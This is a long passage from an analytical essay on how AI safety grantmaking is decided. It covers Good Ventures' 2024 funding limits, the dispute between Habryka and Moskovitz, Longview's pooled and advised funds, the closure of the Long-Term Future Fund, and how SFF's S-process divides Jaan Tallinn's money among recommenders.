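Habryka argued that the announcement had misdescribed the new policy. If a funder leaves one area, he said, an organisation that works in several should still be able to get money for the others. Lightcone could no longer get a grant for its AI safety work, even though Good Ventures was still funding AI safety. Habryka called the policy a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he couldn't know every grantee. Habryka thanked him for his candour and said he would not call the announcement a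 lie, but it should have made this clearer.

Habryka's argument is stronger. Suppose a group receives $2 million for AI policy and $100,000 for research on digital minds. If its donor stops funding digital minds research, the group loses $100,000. But if the donor refuses to fund anyone associated with that research, the group loses all $2.1 million, and other groups have a strong reason never to start such work. The figure of less than 5% includes only grants that ended, not projects that people abandoned or never proposed. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, but said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

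Habryka is less reliable on how far the limits reached. He had lost his own funding, and he believed the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were bad for the world. Later in 2024 he listed many organisations that he thought could no longer get money from them, including Redwood Research, though he said he was quite uncertain about Redwood. Coefficient has since funded Redwood, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Either his guess was wrong or the limits loosened within about a year.

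In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, the grantmakers were turning down some work that the donor would have accepted. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one. One reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the focus on reputation too narrow, while Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline of his account.

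Both men wanted more donors but disagreed about what would attract them. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and thought its fringe was part of the reason. Habryka believed that its strange ideas had attracted Tallinn and two other wealthy donors, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Neither offered much evidence, and both could be right about different donors.

### Conservative AI policy groups

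Posting as lukeprog in November 2024, Muehlhauser tried to correct some of the rumours (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). He wrote that his organisation turned down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular rejections were wrong. He also wrote that Good Ventures was among the most flexible donors his team advised. That may well be true, but the 2024 limits could still do a lot of damage, because a donor who supplies more than half of a field's money can leave a whole category short by refusing to fund it, whereas one who supplies 1% has little effect even if it dislikes most of the field.

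Muehlhauser also wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy groups to several funders. A reader asked whether Good Ventures was one of them. The reader said this mattered because someone who learns that the largest donor won't fund a niche might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had told his team some time earlier that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and far from the ban on anything slightly right of centre that Habryka had described. Another reader asked which kinds he meant.

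Critics and defenders also argued over past grants. Open Philanthropy had funded immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. But the second grant dates from 2021 and neither was related to AI, so they are weak evidence about AI policy funding after 2024. One participant had an OpenAI model search the list of 2024 grants for right-leaning American policy groups and concluded there were none, but admitted the method was rough. The evidence fits Muehlhauser's account of a real but partial limit.

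Muehlhauser said the limit shouldn't discourage anyone, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work. He thought there was a shortage of good projects, which his team had been looking for for years. Habryka replied that founders don't start organisations when they expect the main donor to refuse them, so the limit could be causing the shortage. The long search is some evidence against Habryka's explanation if it began before the limit did, but Muehlhauser gave no dates.

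### The gaps in the 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund round

Benjamin Todd saw some of the effects as a recommender for SFF. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding. His list mixes obstacles of very different kinds:

| Work short of money | What kept Good Ventures' money away | What could change that |
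|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks, digital minds, the rationality community, high-school outreach | The donor had stopped funding them | The donor's change of mind, or another donor |
| Technical safety nonprofits | Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring grantmakers | More staff |
| Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | Staff judged it not good enough | A grantmaker with other views |
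| Many think tanks outside the US | They didn't want to appear under American influence | Local donors |
| Political campaigns | Foundations can't contribute to them | Individual donors |

Todd guessed that many of these organisations could access only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than usual in the SFF round. A project could therefore go unfunded even if it did 1.4 times as much good per dollar as the weakest one Good Ventures would accept.

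Other donors can fund the work that the largest donor refuses if they have enough money. Suppose a field has $100 million, of which $25 million belongs to other donors. If they leave everything else to the largest donor, they can cover $20 million of good projects in the refused areas, but not $40 million. SFF moved in this direction, giving out more than $19 million after an initial target of $5 million to $15 million, partly because the neglected projects looked so attractive. This still wasn't enough, and SFF published a list of groups that would have received more if it had spent another $5 million or $10 million. Lightcone faced a major shortfall, and Non-Trivial, which works with high-school students, was $1 million short.

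Todd was trying to persuade people to donate, and his 25% was a guess. He also thought Republican-leaning groups needed money at about the time Muehlhauser reported that money was available for good conservative projects. The two men may have had different standards. If so, some of those groups were short of money because Open Philanthropy's staff were unimpressed by them, and would have stayed short even if Moskovitz had raised no objection.

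### What has happened to the gaps since

Other donors filled some of the gaps within months. McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to support the Wild Animal Initiative, the Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy set up a consortium on digital minds with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). The consortium offered research fellowships, help for people changing careers and money for applied projects. Longview invited another set of applications on the subject, due in July 2026, in its *Request for Proposals*.

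Good Ventures then relaxed some of its limits. In October 2025 Berger announced that it was open to recommendations on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. He did not think this was a huge change in practice, because his staff could already take many such projects to other donors. He did not mention the rationality community or high-school outreach.

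The shortage of technical grantmakers eased once Open Philanthropy had built its new team, without any donor having to change their mind.

Moskovitz has also become more willing to let outsiders spend his money. In 2024 he wrote that he might return to the idea of an independent grantmaker in some years, if a real plurality of donors proved impossible. In 2026 he helped pay for SFF's main round, in which people outside Coefficient divide the money. He may still object to some of their choices, but he has accepted part of the risk he was trying to escape in 2024.

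### How to tell a forbidden grant from an unwanted one

When a donor rules out a type of grant, no grantmaker spending that donor's money can make it. Grantmakers choose which of the remaining options to fund. Hiring a second grantmaker therefore helps an applicant whom the first one disliked, but an applicant whom the donor has ruled out needs another donor.

Both the staff's judgment and the donor's limits restricted Lightcone's funding. In about 2023, by Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy's staff kept him waiting for six months and then told him that they wouldn't fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. He had hoped for money to build Lightspeed Grants, a system to help new donors distribute their giving. The staff seem to have made that choice themselves because they thought the work was a poor use of money. A year later, Good Ventures' limits prevented the staff from funding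 any of Lightcone's work, whatever they thought of it.

Habryka knew the difference because he could question the people involved. For most applicants, a single rejection is almost no evidence of a secret ban. If a funder rejects 95% of new proposals anyway, a ban raises the chance of rejection only from 95% to 100%. An organization without a grant may never have been rejected. Habryka pointed out that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest.

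Lost renewals are more informative. Suppose a funder normally renews 80% of its grants and decides each case separately. The chance that three groups in the same category all lose their funding is 0.2³, or 0.8%, while under a ban it is 100%. Three losses would therefore be strong evidence of a decision about the whole category. But the staff, rather than the donor, could have made that decision if they had come to think the category was a poor use of money.

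A better test is whether the staff recommend the project to other funders. Muehlhauser invited groups that Good Ventures wouldn't support to apply anyway, and promised to pass on strong proposals. His team had already helped move money to some organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Such a recommendation shows that the staff want the work funded, so the obstacle is probably the donor or the grantee's need for money from other sources. An applicant can ask whether the staff have made one.

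The answer becomes less useful the longer a limit has been in place. Grantmakers who can't fund an area have little reason to study it or look for founders there, and after a few years they may have no strong projects to recommend. Habryka suspected that staff who need to stay on good terms with their main donor also gradually come to share the donor's doubts.

After leaving Coefficient, Hazell warned future grantmakers that donors sometimes have "firm preferences" against work the grantmaker would like to support. He added in a footnote that this had not been a huge issue for him but had been a much bigger one for others he knew. The size of the problem probably depends on which area a grantmaker covers.

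Hazell also regularly saw proposals that might have deserved a grant go unfunded or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. At least in his part of the field, a shortage of grantmakers seems to have stopped more good work than Good Ventures' prohibitions did. A rejected applicant who suspects Moskovitz was behind the decision may have been turned down only because the team was too busy.

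## Longview Philanthropy and other funds that pool many donors

Good Ventures can rule out a whole type of grant. The donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund for reducing extreme risks from new technologies, could not rule out a single one. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million, about $690 each on average, and the staff of Longview Philanthropy used the money for six grants. If the gifts had all been the same size, the effective number of donors would have been 2,171. The effective number of deciders was 1. (A notice from 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, gives "more than 2,000" donors for the fund's whole life, so 2,171 may be a running total.)

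Longview mainly advises very rich donors. It took on the public fund in 2022 at the request of Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that encourages people to give more and give effectively.

### What small donors handed over

Four people managed the fund: Longview's chief executive, two specialists in nuclear weapons and one in AI. Under the general rule in Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, at least two staff members must consider a grant exceptional. For the public fund, the managers also preferred projects whose case a wide range of donors would understand, and projects that would benefit from having many funders. Donors could read these criteria before they gave, but they had no vote on the grants. They learned the details from an annual report and could stop giving if they disliked what they read.

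*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that Longview's internal files almost always discussed the case against a grant, while the early public reports did not. Townsend mostly blamed his own employer, Giving What We Can, which had written those reports. He still recommended the fund because the reasoning he saw was careful. But he had about ten working days for the evaluation and saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so he could say little about what the team tended to reject.

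The donors did have one kind of influence, because a large donor base can narrow what a fund supports without any donor asking for it. The grants had to make sense to thousands of people, so the managers had a reason to pass over odd or technical projects, even ones they thought were better.

Pooling donations can also make some grants possible. Longview Philanthropy reported that more than half of the fund's money in 2024 went to six civil society groups helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The groups needed money quickly, and from many sources so that nobody could say they spoke for one interest group.

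Where a grantee has no such need, small donors may influence the field even less than they appear to. Giving What We Can warned in *Longview Philanthropy* that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. Suppose the fund gives $150,000 to a think tank that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded in full. The think tank's budget stays the same, and Coefficient has $150,000 left for the next project on its list. The small donors have in effect paid for a grant that Coefficient's staff chose. Giving What We Can considered this good, but conceded that donors whose values differ from the major funders' might not.

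Longview stopped taking donations for the fund in September 2026. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million in four years. Longview said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that its strength lies in advising major donors. The $1.5 million from small donors equaled about 2% of the money Longview directed in 2025, which helps explain the decision.

### Who has the last word

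Longview offers richer donors more information, and the richest can keep control as well:

| Arrangement | Size of gift | Who makes the final decision | What donors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund (closing) | Any | Longview's staff | A public report after the grants |
| Frontier AI Fund | Over $100,000 | Longview's staff | A private report after the grants |
| Advised giving | Over $1 million a year | The donor | A written case for each grant, before deciding |

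The written case in the last row includes the premises behind the grant, the best argument against it and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. Once the donor approves, Longview checks the recipient's governance and legal status, and the donor sends the money from their own foundation or account. A donor who dislikes one recommendation in five can refuse it, whereas in a pooled fund they would have to accept all five or leave.

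The Frontier AI Fund, which started in December 2024, is a pooled fund like the public one, but for large gifts. It raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to an early version of Longview Philanthropy's page *Frontier AI Fund*. The $20 million is 13 times what the public fund raised in 2025. Longview Philanthropy has since removed the dollar figures from the page. It keeps the reports on its private funds confidential so that the funds can back riskier or more sensitive projects. Confidentiality frees the staff from having to please a wide audience, but outsiders can't check how they use that freedom.

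Longview's reported total for 2025 rose from over $50 million in November to over $60 million and finally to over $75 million, probably because it was updating a running total. All three figures cover nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the $60 million that Manifund lists for AI safety may be too high. By June 2026, Longview reported on its website that it had directed $266 million to AI risk since 2018, up from $89 million at the end of 2025. If both numbers were current when Longview posted them, it directed $177 million in about six months, close to its $200 million target for the whole year.

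Longview Philanthropy's AI staff divide the subject among themselves, according to the staff list in its *About*. For example, one leads on protecting AI models from theft and sabotage, and another on ways to verify how companies use computing power. Its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* offers "significant autonomy" and, for program officers, ownership of entire sub-areas. On a narrow topic, a donor may therefore be relying on the judgement of one or two people.

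### How often donors depart from the advice

Longview doesn't publish the share of its recommendations that donors decline. Coefficient's outside donors turned down most of what its staff recommended, but Longview's donors may behave differently, especially if they came to Longview because they had no firm views of their own.

Even a published approval rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose an adviser likes ten projects and a donor would fund four of them. If the adviser sends all ten, the donor approves 40%. An adviser who knows the donor well might send only five, including those four, and the donor would then approve 80%, though the same four projects get funded. A high approval rate can therefore mean that the donor defers to the adviser or that the adviser has learned to leave out projects the donor would reject. Distinguishing the two would require knowing which projects the adviser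 liked but never sent.

Some records show donors accepting fund managers' recommendations. Longview's 2024 list includes a grant that its public fund and some of its advised donors jointly made to Pacific Forum, which organises talks between American and Chinese experts. The records of Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund are more informative. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give their money away, lists the pooled fund's grants separately from "advised" grants, which outside philanthropists paid for on the fund managers' recommendation. Three advised grants from 2023 and early 2024 total $5.7 million, while the pooled fund had granted only $3.6 million in total by the end of 2025. The managers therefore moved more money by persuading donors than through the pooled fund, though the list omits donors they failed to persuade.

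An adviser's independence from other funders also matters. Longview advises donors free of charge, so it needs other funding to pay its staff. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists a general support grant of almost $16 million in October 2024, after an earlier one of $4 million. A donor who asks Longview for a second opinion on Coefficient's judgement is therefore asking an organisation that Coefficient has helped fund. But Longview does not seem to have followed its funder's preferences very closely. It set up its private fund for digital minds in 2025, before Good Ventures was willing to fund that subject again.

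### Pools that depend on one or two people

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has about one full-time grantmaker, JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock. He started it in September 2023 to move quickly on urgent gaps. An early profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, reports that the fund raised more than $10 million. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* now reports more than $30 million and more than 150 grants. According to an unfinished profile by the forecasting company Manifold (2025), the fund's donors were individuals who each gave between $100,000 and $10 million a year.

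If the forecast of $40 million for 2026 is right, Zhang allocates almost four times as much money as Longview directs per staff member working on AI. The main benefit is speed, but the fund has no application form and its website was still a placeholder in November 2026, so researchers Zhang doesn't know have to find a way to reach him.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), by contrast, took donations from the public, accepted applications from anyone and specialised in small grants. From 2017 to 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the group it belonged to. That is about $42,000 per grant, compared with over $600,000 for each organisation that the Frontier AI Fund supported in its first nine months. The LTFF's managers generally worked on it for only three to ten hours a week, as one of them recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term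 Future Fund*.

The fund kept its judges' hours short partly because it wanted people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, such as research or running organisations. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its outgoing head argued that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about a field. However, the short hours limited the fund's capacity. Its recorded giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and its last detailed report to donors covered the period up to March 2024.

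When the managers decided to step back in August 2026, they closed the fund instead of handing it over, because they thought donors had trusted them personally. About $3.7 million was left. They kept the final say over roughly $2.8 million, most of which they planned to distribute through Lightcone Commons. They gave the other $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, where someone the donors had not chosen will spend it. The donors didn't vote on this arrangement.

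Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, now runs the new fund full-time. He plans to make grants typically below $150,000 and to publish quarterly reports. By November, the fund had not made any of its grants public.

The LTFF's outgoing head also described a limit that came from the fund's legal host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The host had to manage the legal and reputational risk of unusual grants, such as those to individuals, companies and groups working close to politics, and the head had begun "shaping what I was willing to consider" around its needs. He thought this policy was reasonable for the host, and EA Funds is trying to make such grants easier. Still, a single organization can block grants from a pool with thousands of donors, much as the donor can in a fund with only one.

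In the early 2020s, the LTFF was also less independent than its donor list suggested. According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of the LTFF's budget, paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and employed the LTFF's chair.

### The case for pooling

If each of the 2,171 donors had spent ten hours researching a $690 gift, they would together have spent more than ten years of full-time work placing $1.5 million. A small team can do this in a fraction of the time. It also has time to read a budget closely, ask experts for their opinion and check the results a year later. Founders Pledge covers the running costs of its fund separately, so every donated dollar goes to grants.

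EA Funds makes a stronger argument, that pooling can get money to a wider range of grantees. People who give on their own mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need extra money least. A team that reads thousands of applications can find unknown researchers. If that's right, 2,171 independent decisions might have produced a narrower set of grantees than one decision by a well-informed team. EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, and it accepts that some well-connected donors can do better than a fund. Still, the LTFF's record of more than 820 small grants is decent evidence that a pool can reach people whom large funders would not bother with.

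It is less clear that pooling itself makes grantmaking faster. A pool has money ready before an opportunity appears, but someone still has to find the opportunity. Longview says its public fund could act within days, and AISTOF's purpose is to fund quickly. But the Founders Pledge fund took in $8.3 million in 2025 and granted $1.7 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. In early December it still held $7.5 million, about two-thirds of all the money it had ever received, though much of that had just arrived and Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it within a few quarters. In the first half of 2026, the fund's team directed $1.2 million to five AI projects, of which members of the Founders Pledge community paid $200,000 themselves, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

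The main objection to pooling is that it replaces many donors' judgements with one manager's, so the manager's blind spots affect all of their money. This matters less for people who would otherwise have copied a list of famous charities than for someone like the donor who gives AISTOF several million dollars a year, who could afford to hire a grantmaker and so add another decision-maker to the field.

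### Whether competing funds restore diversity

Donors who dislike one manager's judgement can in principle move their money to another, which would give funds a reason to differ. But this requires donors to know how the managers think. In the discussion of Longview's 2025 post, one reader endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the fund for digital minds. The reader feared that the digital minds fund would draw people into studying whether today's AI systems are conscious, and away from asking what kinds of minds will eventually exist in enormous numbers. The manager replied that he also cared about the long-term question, but thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to prepare for it. Few people giving $690 could have had this exchange, and most would have chosen a fund by its name.

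Giving What We Can tried to make the choice for such donors through its Risks and Resilience Fund, which gives to other funds. In 2023 it found no clear reason to prefer Longview's public fund to the LTFF, so it split the money equally. Both of those funds have since closed. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy. The charity will hold at least part of the donations it receives from October onwards until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027. Several AI funds are still open to the public, but small donors currently have no independent evaluation of them to consult.

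The funds also tend to support some of the same organisations. Longview's public fund and Founders Pledge have both supported Pacific Forum and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The largest of the five AI grants from Founders Pledge, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which already had money from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. A few shared grantees prove little, since good projects should appeal to more than one grantmaker and some of them want many funders. But moving money from one of these funds to another won't always support different work.

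Sometimes funders merge their decisions deliberately. In 2025, Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders set up a consortium on nuclear risk, which received almost 500 applications and chose 12. Applicants filled in one form instead of four, and the funders could make larger grants together. But an applicant who was rejected also lost the chance to persuade each of the four funders separately.

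Differences in size also limit competition. If each organisation counts as one decider, the effective number of deciders among the five is 2.3, based on Manifund's 2026 forecasts for Longview, Astralis, AISTOF and the Transformative AI Fund, plus $2 million for Founders Pledge's AI grants. The true figure is somewhat higher, because much of Longview's money belongs to advised donors who can reject its recommendations.

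Researchers have even less choice among these funds than donors do. Manifund reports that Longview had no call for proposals open in November 2026, that Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, and that AISTOF has no open application. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from anyone at any time, but it expects to give away only $4 million this year, about 1% of the five funds' total. A donor can switch funds by sending an email, but a researcher overlooked by one fund's manager usually has to wait for another manager to get in touch.

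## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons: recommenders who divide donors' money

In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one donor, Jaan Tallinn, supplied all the money, and twelve recommenders helped him divide it. A researcher needed to excite only one of the twelve, whereas a researcher who fails to impress the manager of a pooled fund gets nothing from any of its donors. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.3 million, more than the $10 million to $20 million the organisers had expected to give.

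SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Oliver Habryka and his team at Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses much the same method for many donors at once.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, whose height shows how much good the recommender thinks the applicant would do with its next dollar. The curve usually falls as the applicant gets more money, because most organisations pay for their most useful plans first. The recommenders then discuss the applicants and redraw their curves as they change their minds. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommenders vote on which topics to discuss.

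Tallinn draws curves too, one for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. For example, he might want one person to direct the first $2 million and then prefer someone else's judgement. His curves determine how much money each recommender can spend.

A computer then simulates the spending. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI and has been a recommender four times, describes this step as the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives a small amount to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. In symbols, if applicant j has xⱼ dollars so far and recommender i values its next dollar at vᵢⱼ(xⱼ), then i gives to the applicant with the highest vᵢⱼ(xⱼ). The gift lowers that value a little, and the next recommender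 takes a turn. When the money runs out, Tallinn looks at the results and can adjust the amounts.

In this example, the donor trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each has $200,000 to give. They give $100,000 per turn, and no applicant can use more than $200,000. The table shows how much each recommender values each applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
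|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project | 8, then 7 | 0, then 0 | 4, then 3.5 |
| Think tank | 6, then 5 | 9, then 7 | 7.5, then 6 |
| Training course | 5, then 4 | 8, then 6 | 6.5, then 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory project, which she values at 8. Ben then gives $100,000 to the think tank, which he values at 9. Ana gives her next $100,000 to the theory project again, which she now values at 7, because the think tank already has its first $100,000 and she values its second at only 5. Ben gives his next $100,000 to the training course, because he values its first $100,000 at 8 and the think tank's second at 7. The theory project ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each.

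A committee that went by the average would have funded the think tank first, at 7.5, then the course at 6.5, the think tank again at 6 and the course again at 5. The money would have run out before the theory project got anything. Ben thinks the project is worthless and can't stop Ana from funding it, but the donor can. If the donor trusted Ana with $100,000 and Ben with $300,000, the project would get half as much, and if he trusted only Ben, it would get nothing.

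Recommenders can try to cheat. If Ana's favourite were the think tank, she could pretend not to care about it, let Ben fund it and save her own money for projects he dislikes. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do so without being obvious. He credits SFF with shutting out those who try. The method therefore depends partly on trust within a small group, which may be harder to maintain as the group grows.

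### What enthusiasts funded in 2025

SFF's results allow a similar comparison for the twelve real recommenders, because SFF added an artificial judge that spent money according to the average of all their curves. Six recommenders were in the main track. Three in the Freedom Track looked for projects that prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three in the Fairness Track looked for ways for AI to empower the disempowered. All twelve could, and often did, fund eligible applications outside their own track. The table shows four of the grants, in thousands of dollars.

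| Grantee | Main track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Average judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

MIRI is one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of AI, and PIBBSS draws on fields such as biology for ideas about AI safety. Both got almost all their grant money from the three Freedom Track recommenders and none from the average judge. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was a main-track recommender, so a conflict of interest may explain part of the main track's small contribution. FAR.AI got nearly three-quarters of its grant from the average judge, probably because many recommenders liked it but few put it first.

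The average judge gave nothing to 57 of the 88 grants. Those 57 received about $16.8 million, almost half of the total. A committee might still have funded some of them, because the average judge had only $3.6 million to spend and would have worked much further down its list with ten times as much. It may also have skipped some projects because other recommenders had already given them enough. But MIRI would have lost its second $500,000 if the committee had ranked many other applicants above it, which seems quite likely given that its average value at the margin was zero.

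Thirty of the 88 grants, worth $4.5 million, received money from only one of the three tracks and nothing from the average judge. They include the training programme AI Safety Camp, a university laboratory at Cornell and the biosecurity group SecureBio. These grants are the most likely to depend on one or two people, but each track has at least three members, so the figures can't prove that they do.

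The recommender most excited about a project may be wrong. If each of twelve recommenders independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly loving a worthless project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will love it. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant but not block it. At least two disowned the $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. The average recommender still contributed $108,000 to it, so the supporters must have been keen enough to outweigh the objectors.

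How much this matters depends on the project. Failed theoretical research wastes its grant, which at SFF averaged $390,000, and a donor who funds many such long shots can accept that most will fail. But a badly run political campaign can turn officials against the whole field, which also affects the people who objected. The S-process treats both kinds of project alike unless the recommenders or Tallinn correct for the difference.

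### Twelve recommenders with very unequal budgets

SFF had planned to give $2 million to $4 million through each of the two smaller tracks, but the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14.0 million and the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million. The six main-track recommenders directed $15.0 million. The average per recommender was $4.7 million in the Freedom Track, $2.5 million in the main track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track.

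The twelve recommenders are therefore equivalent to fewer than twelve equal deciders. If the recommenders within each track had equal budgets, and each of the twelve gets credit for a twelfth of the average judge's money, the effective number of deciders was 9.6. If one person directed all the money in each track, it was 2.7. From the track totals alone, the number could be anywhere between the two. Even 2.7 is well above the effective number of donors, which is 1.

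The Freedom Track directed more than three times its planned maximum, which is also the best available evidence of the donor's influence. Recommenders can't increase their own budgets, so Tallinn must have put a high value on at least one of the track's three recommenders in his curves. Good applications may have encouraged him, but he could have funded the same applications through the main track's recommenders if he had trusted them more and they had agreed.

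### How far Tallinn's priorities bind the recommenders

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities to guide each round, but they are looser than Good Ventures' limits. According to SFF's FAQ, as reproduced by Granted AI, recommenders may fund work outside his priority areas and sometimes do. Habryka, who has built software for SFF, says Tallinn recruits people he respects with quite different views and gives them a lot of latitude. Habryka says Tallinn's money has paid for longevity research, a pronatalist website and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

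Most of the money still goes to AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), AI received about $29 million of the $34.3 million and biosecurity received $2.5 million, with the small remainder spread over subjects including fertility, forecasting and mathematics. Nobody had to enforce this focus, because people with AI projects know that SFF funds such work and apply, and Tallinn tends to invite judges who already think AI is important.

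In its plans for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave some of Tallinn's money a more explicit purpose by adding three theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has separate recommenders who know the subject. The organisers wanted to reach projects that earlier rounds had tended to miss, and it was easier to find recommenders who already cared about animals, for example, than to tell the existing ones to care more.

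According to the same plans, the donor can shape a round before any recommender draws a curve. SFF and its funders together draw up the list of possible recommenders. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who can approve fast grants. An applicant needs a Speculator's approval to be sure of a place in the round, and more than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had it. Speculators consider Tallinn's priorities as well as their own view of the project. A recommender can add an application that no Speculator approved, but this is rare.

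Besides screening, Speculators make early grants. By the time SFF announced its 2025 results, they had already paid out $6.2 million of the recommended money. In seven cases they had given a project more than the recommenders later thought it should get, and the projects kept the excess, which totalled $590,000. For small organisations, one Speculator's early decision can matter more than the long process that follows.

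Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts, and he may fund projects that the S-process as a whole didn't support. The published grants already include his adjustments, so outsiders can't tell how many he changed. Comparing the simulated amounts with the final ones would be the most direct way to measure how independent the recommenders are.

Tallinn seems to restrict the recommenders tightly to a field but leave them mostly free to choose projects within it. If he were picking the projects himself, it would be odd for him to fund one that at least two of his own advisers had publicly disowned. His main power is in choosing the recommenders. When he comes to doubt a recommender's taste, he gives them a smaller budget or doesn't invite them the next year, without having to dispute any particular grant.

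SFF passes a little of this power to other donors. In 2025, 29 grantees took part of their money as *matching pledges*, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. The grantee chooses the rate, and the algorithm rewards applicants who accept such a pledge because outside money makes Tallinn's go further. The pledges totaled $8.8 million, and the grantees had to raise about $15.4 million from others to claim all of it. FAR.AI chose a rate of 25 cents per dollar raised, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect $719,000.

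A pledge like this gives outsiders real influence over whether a small group without other supporters receives Tallinn's money. It probably makes little difference to FAR.AI, which already had several large funders. When Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, one former grantee likewise complained that much of the money counted towards these matches would have come anyway.

### Nine minutes per application

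SFF's 2026 plan named Tallinn as the only funder and set aside $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks. After Moskovitz joined, the two put in $63 million in roughly equal parts, more than twice the top of the planned range. The effective number of donors rose from 1 to 2.0, while the planned number of recommenders stayed at twelve. If the recommenders had equal budgets, each directed more than $5 million.

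SFF expects a recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round. Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 more than 200 applications remained after the Speculators had filtered them. In 30 hours, a recommender would have about nine minutes for each application, before setting aside any time for meetings, and would direct about $175,000 per hour of work. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt "starved for time".

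Better software and AI tools helped, but SFF required everyone to look at every application, sometimes several times, which took up much of their time and produced little insight. Mowshowitz concluded that "the process was clearly breaking down". He also thought the specific criticisms in a post by someone he calls only Zack were valid, though his overall view of SFF remained positive.

This weakens the case for having many recommenders. The theory project in the example was funded because Ana had read and understood the application. With nine minutes each, Ana and Ben would both rely on what they already knew, and a project from an unknown researcher might have no strong supporter. Twelve hurried people who recognise the same names can produce a narrower set of grants than three people with time to read. SFF's earlier rule that at least one recommender must investigate each application gives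 some protection, but that recommender may not be the one who would see its merit.

The round was short of money as well as time. Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his choices get "vastly more" than the round could give, and he thought the opportunities were much better than in earlier years. A third donor would therefore have been useful even if the number of recommenders had stayed at twelve.

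### How funders follow evaluators on Lightcone Commons

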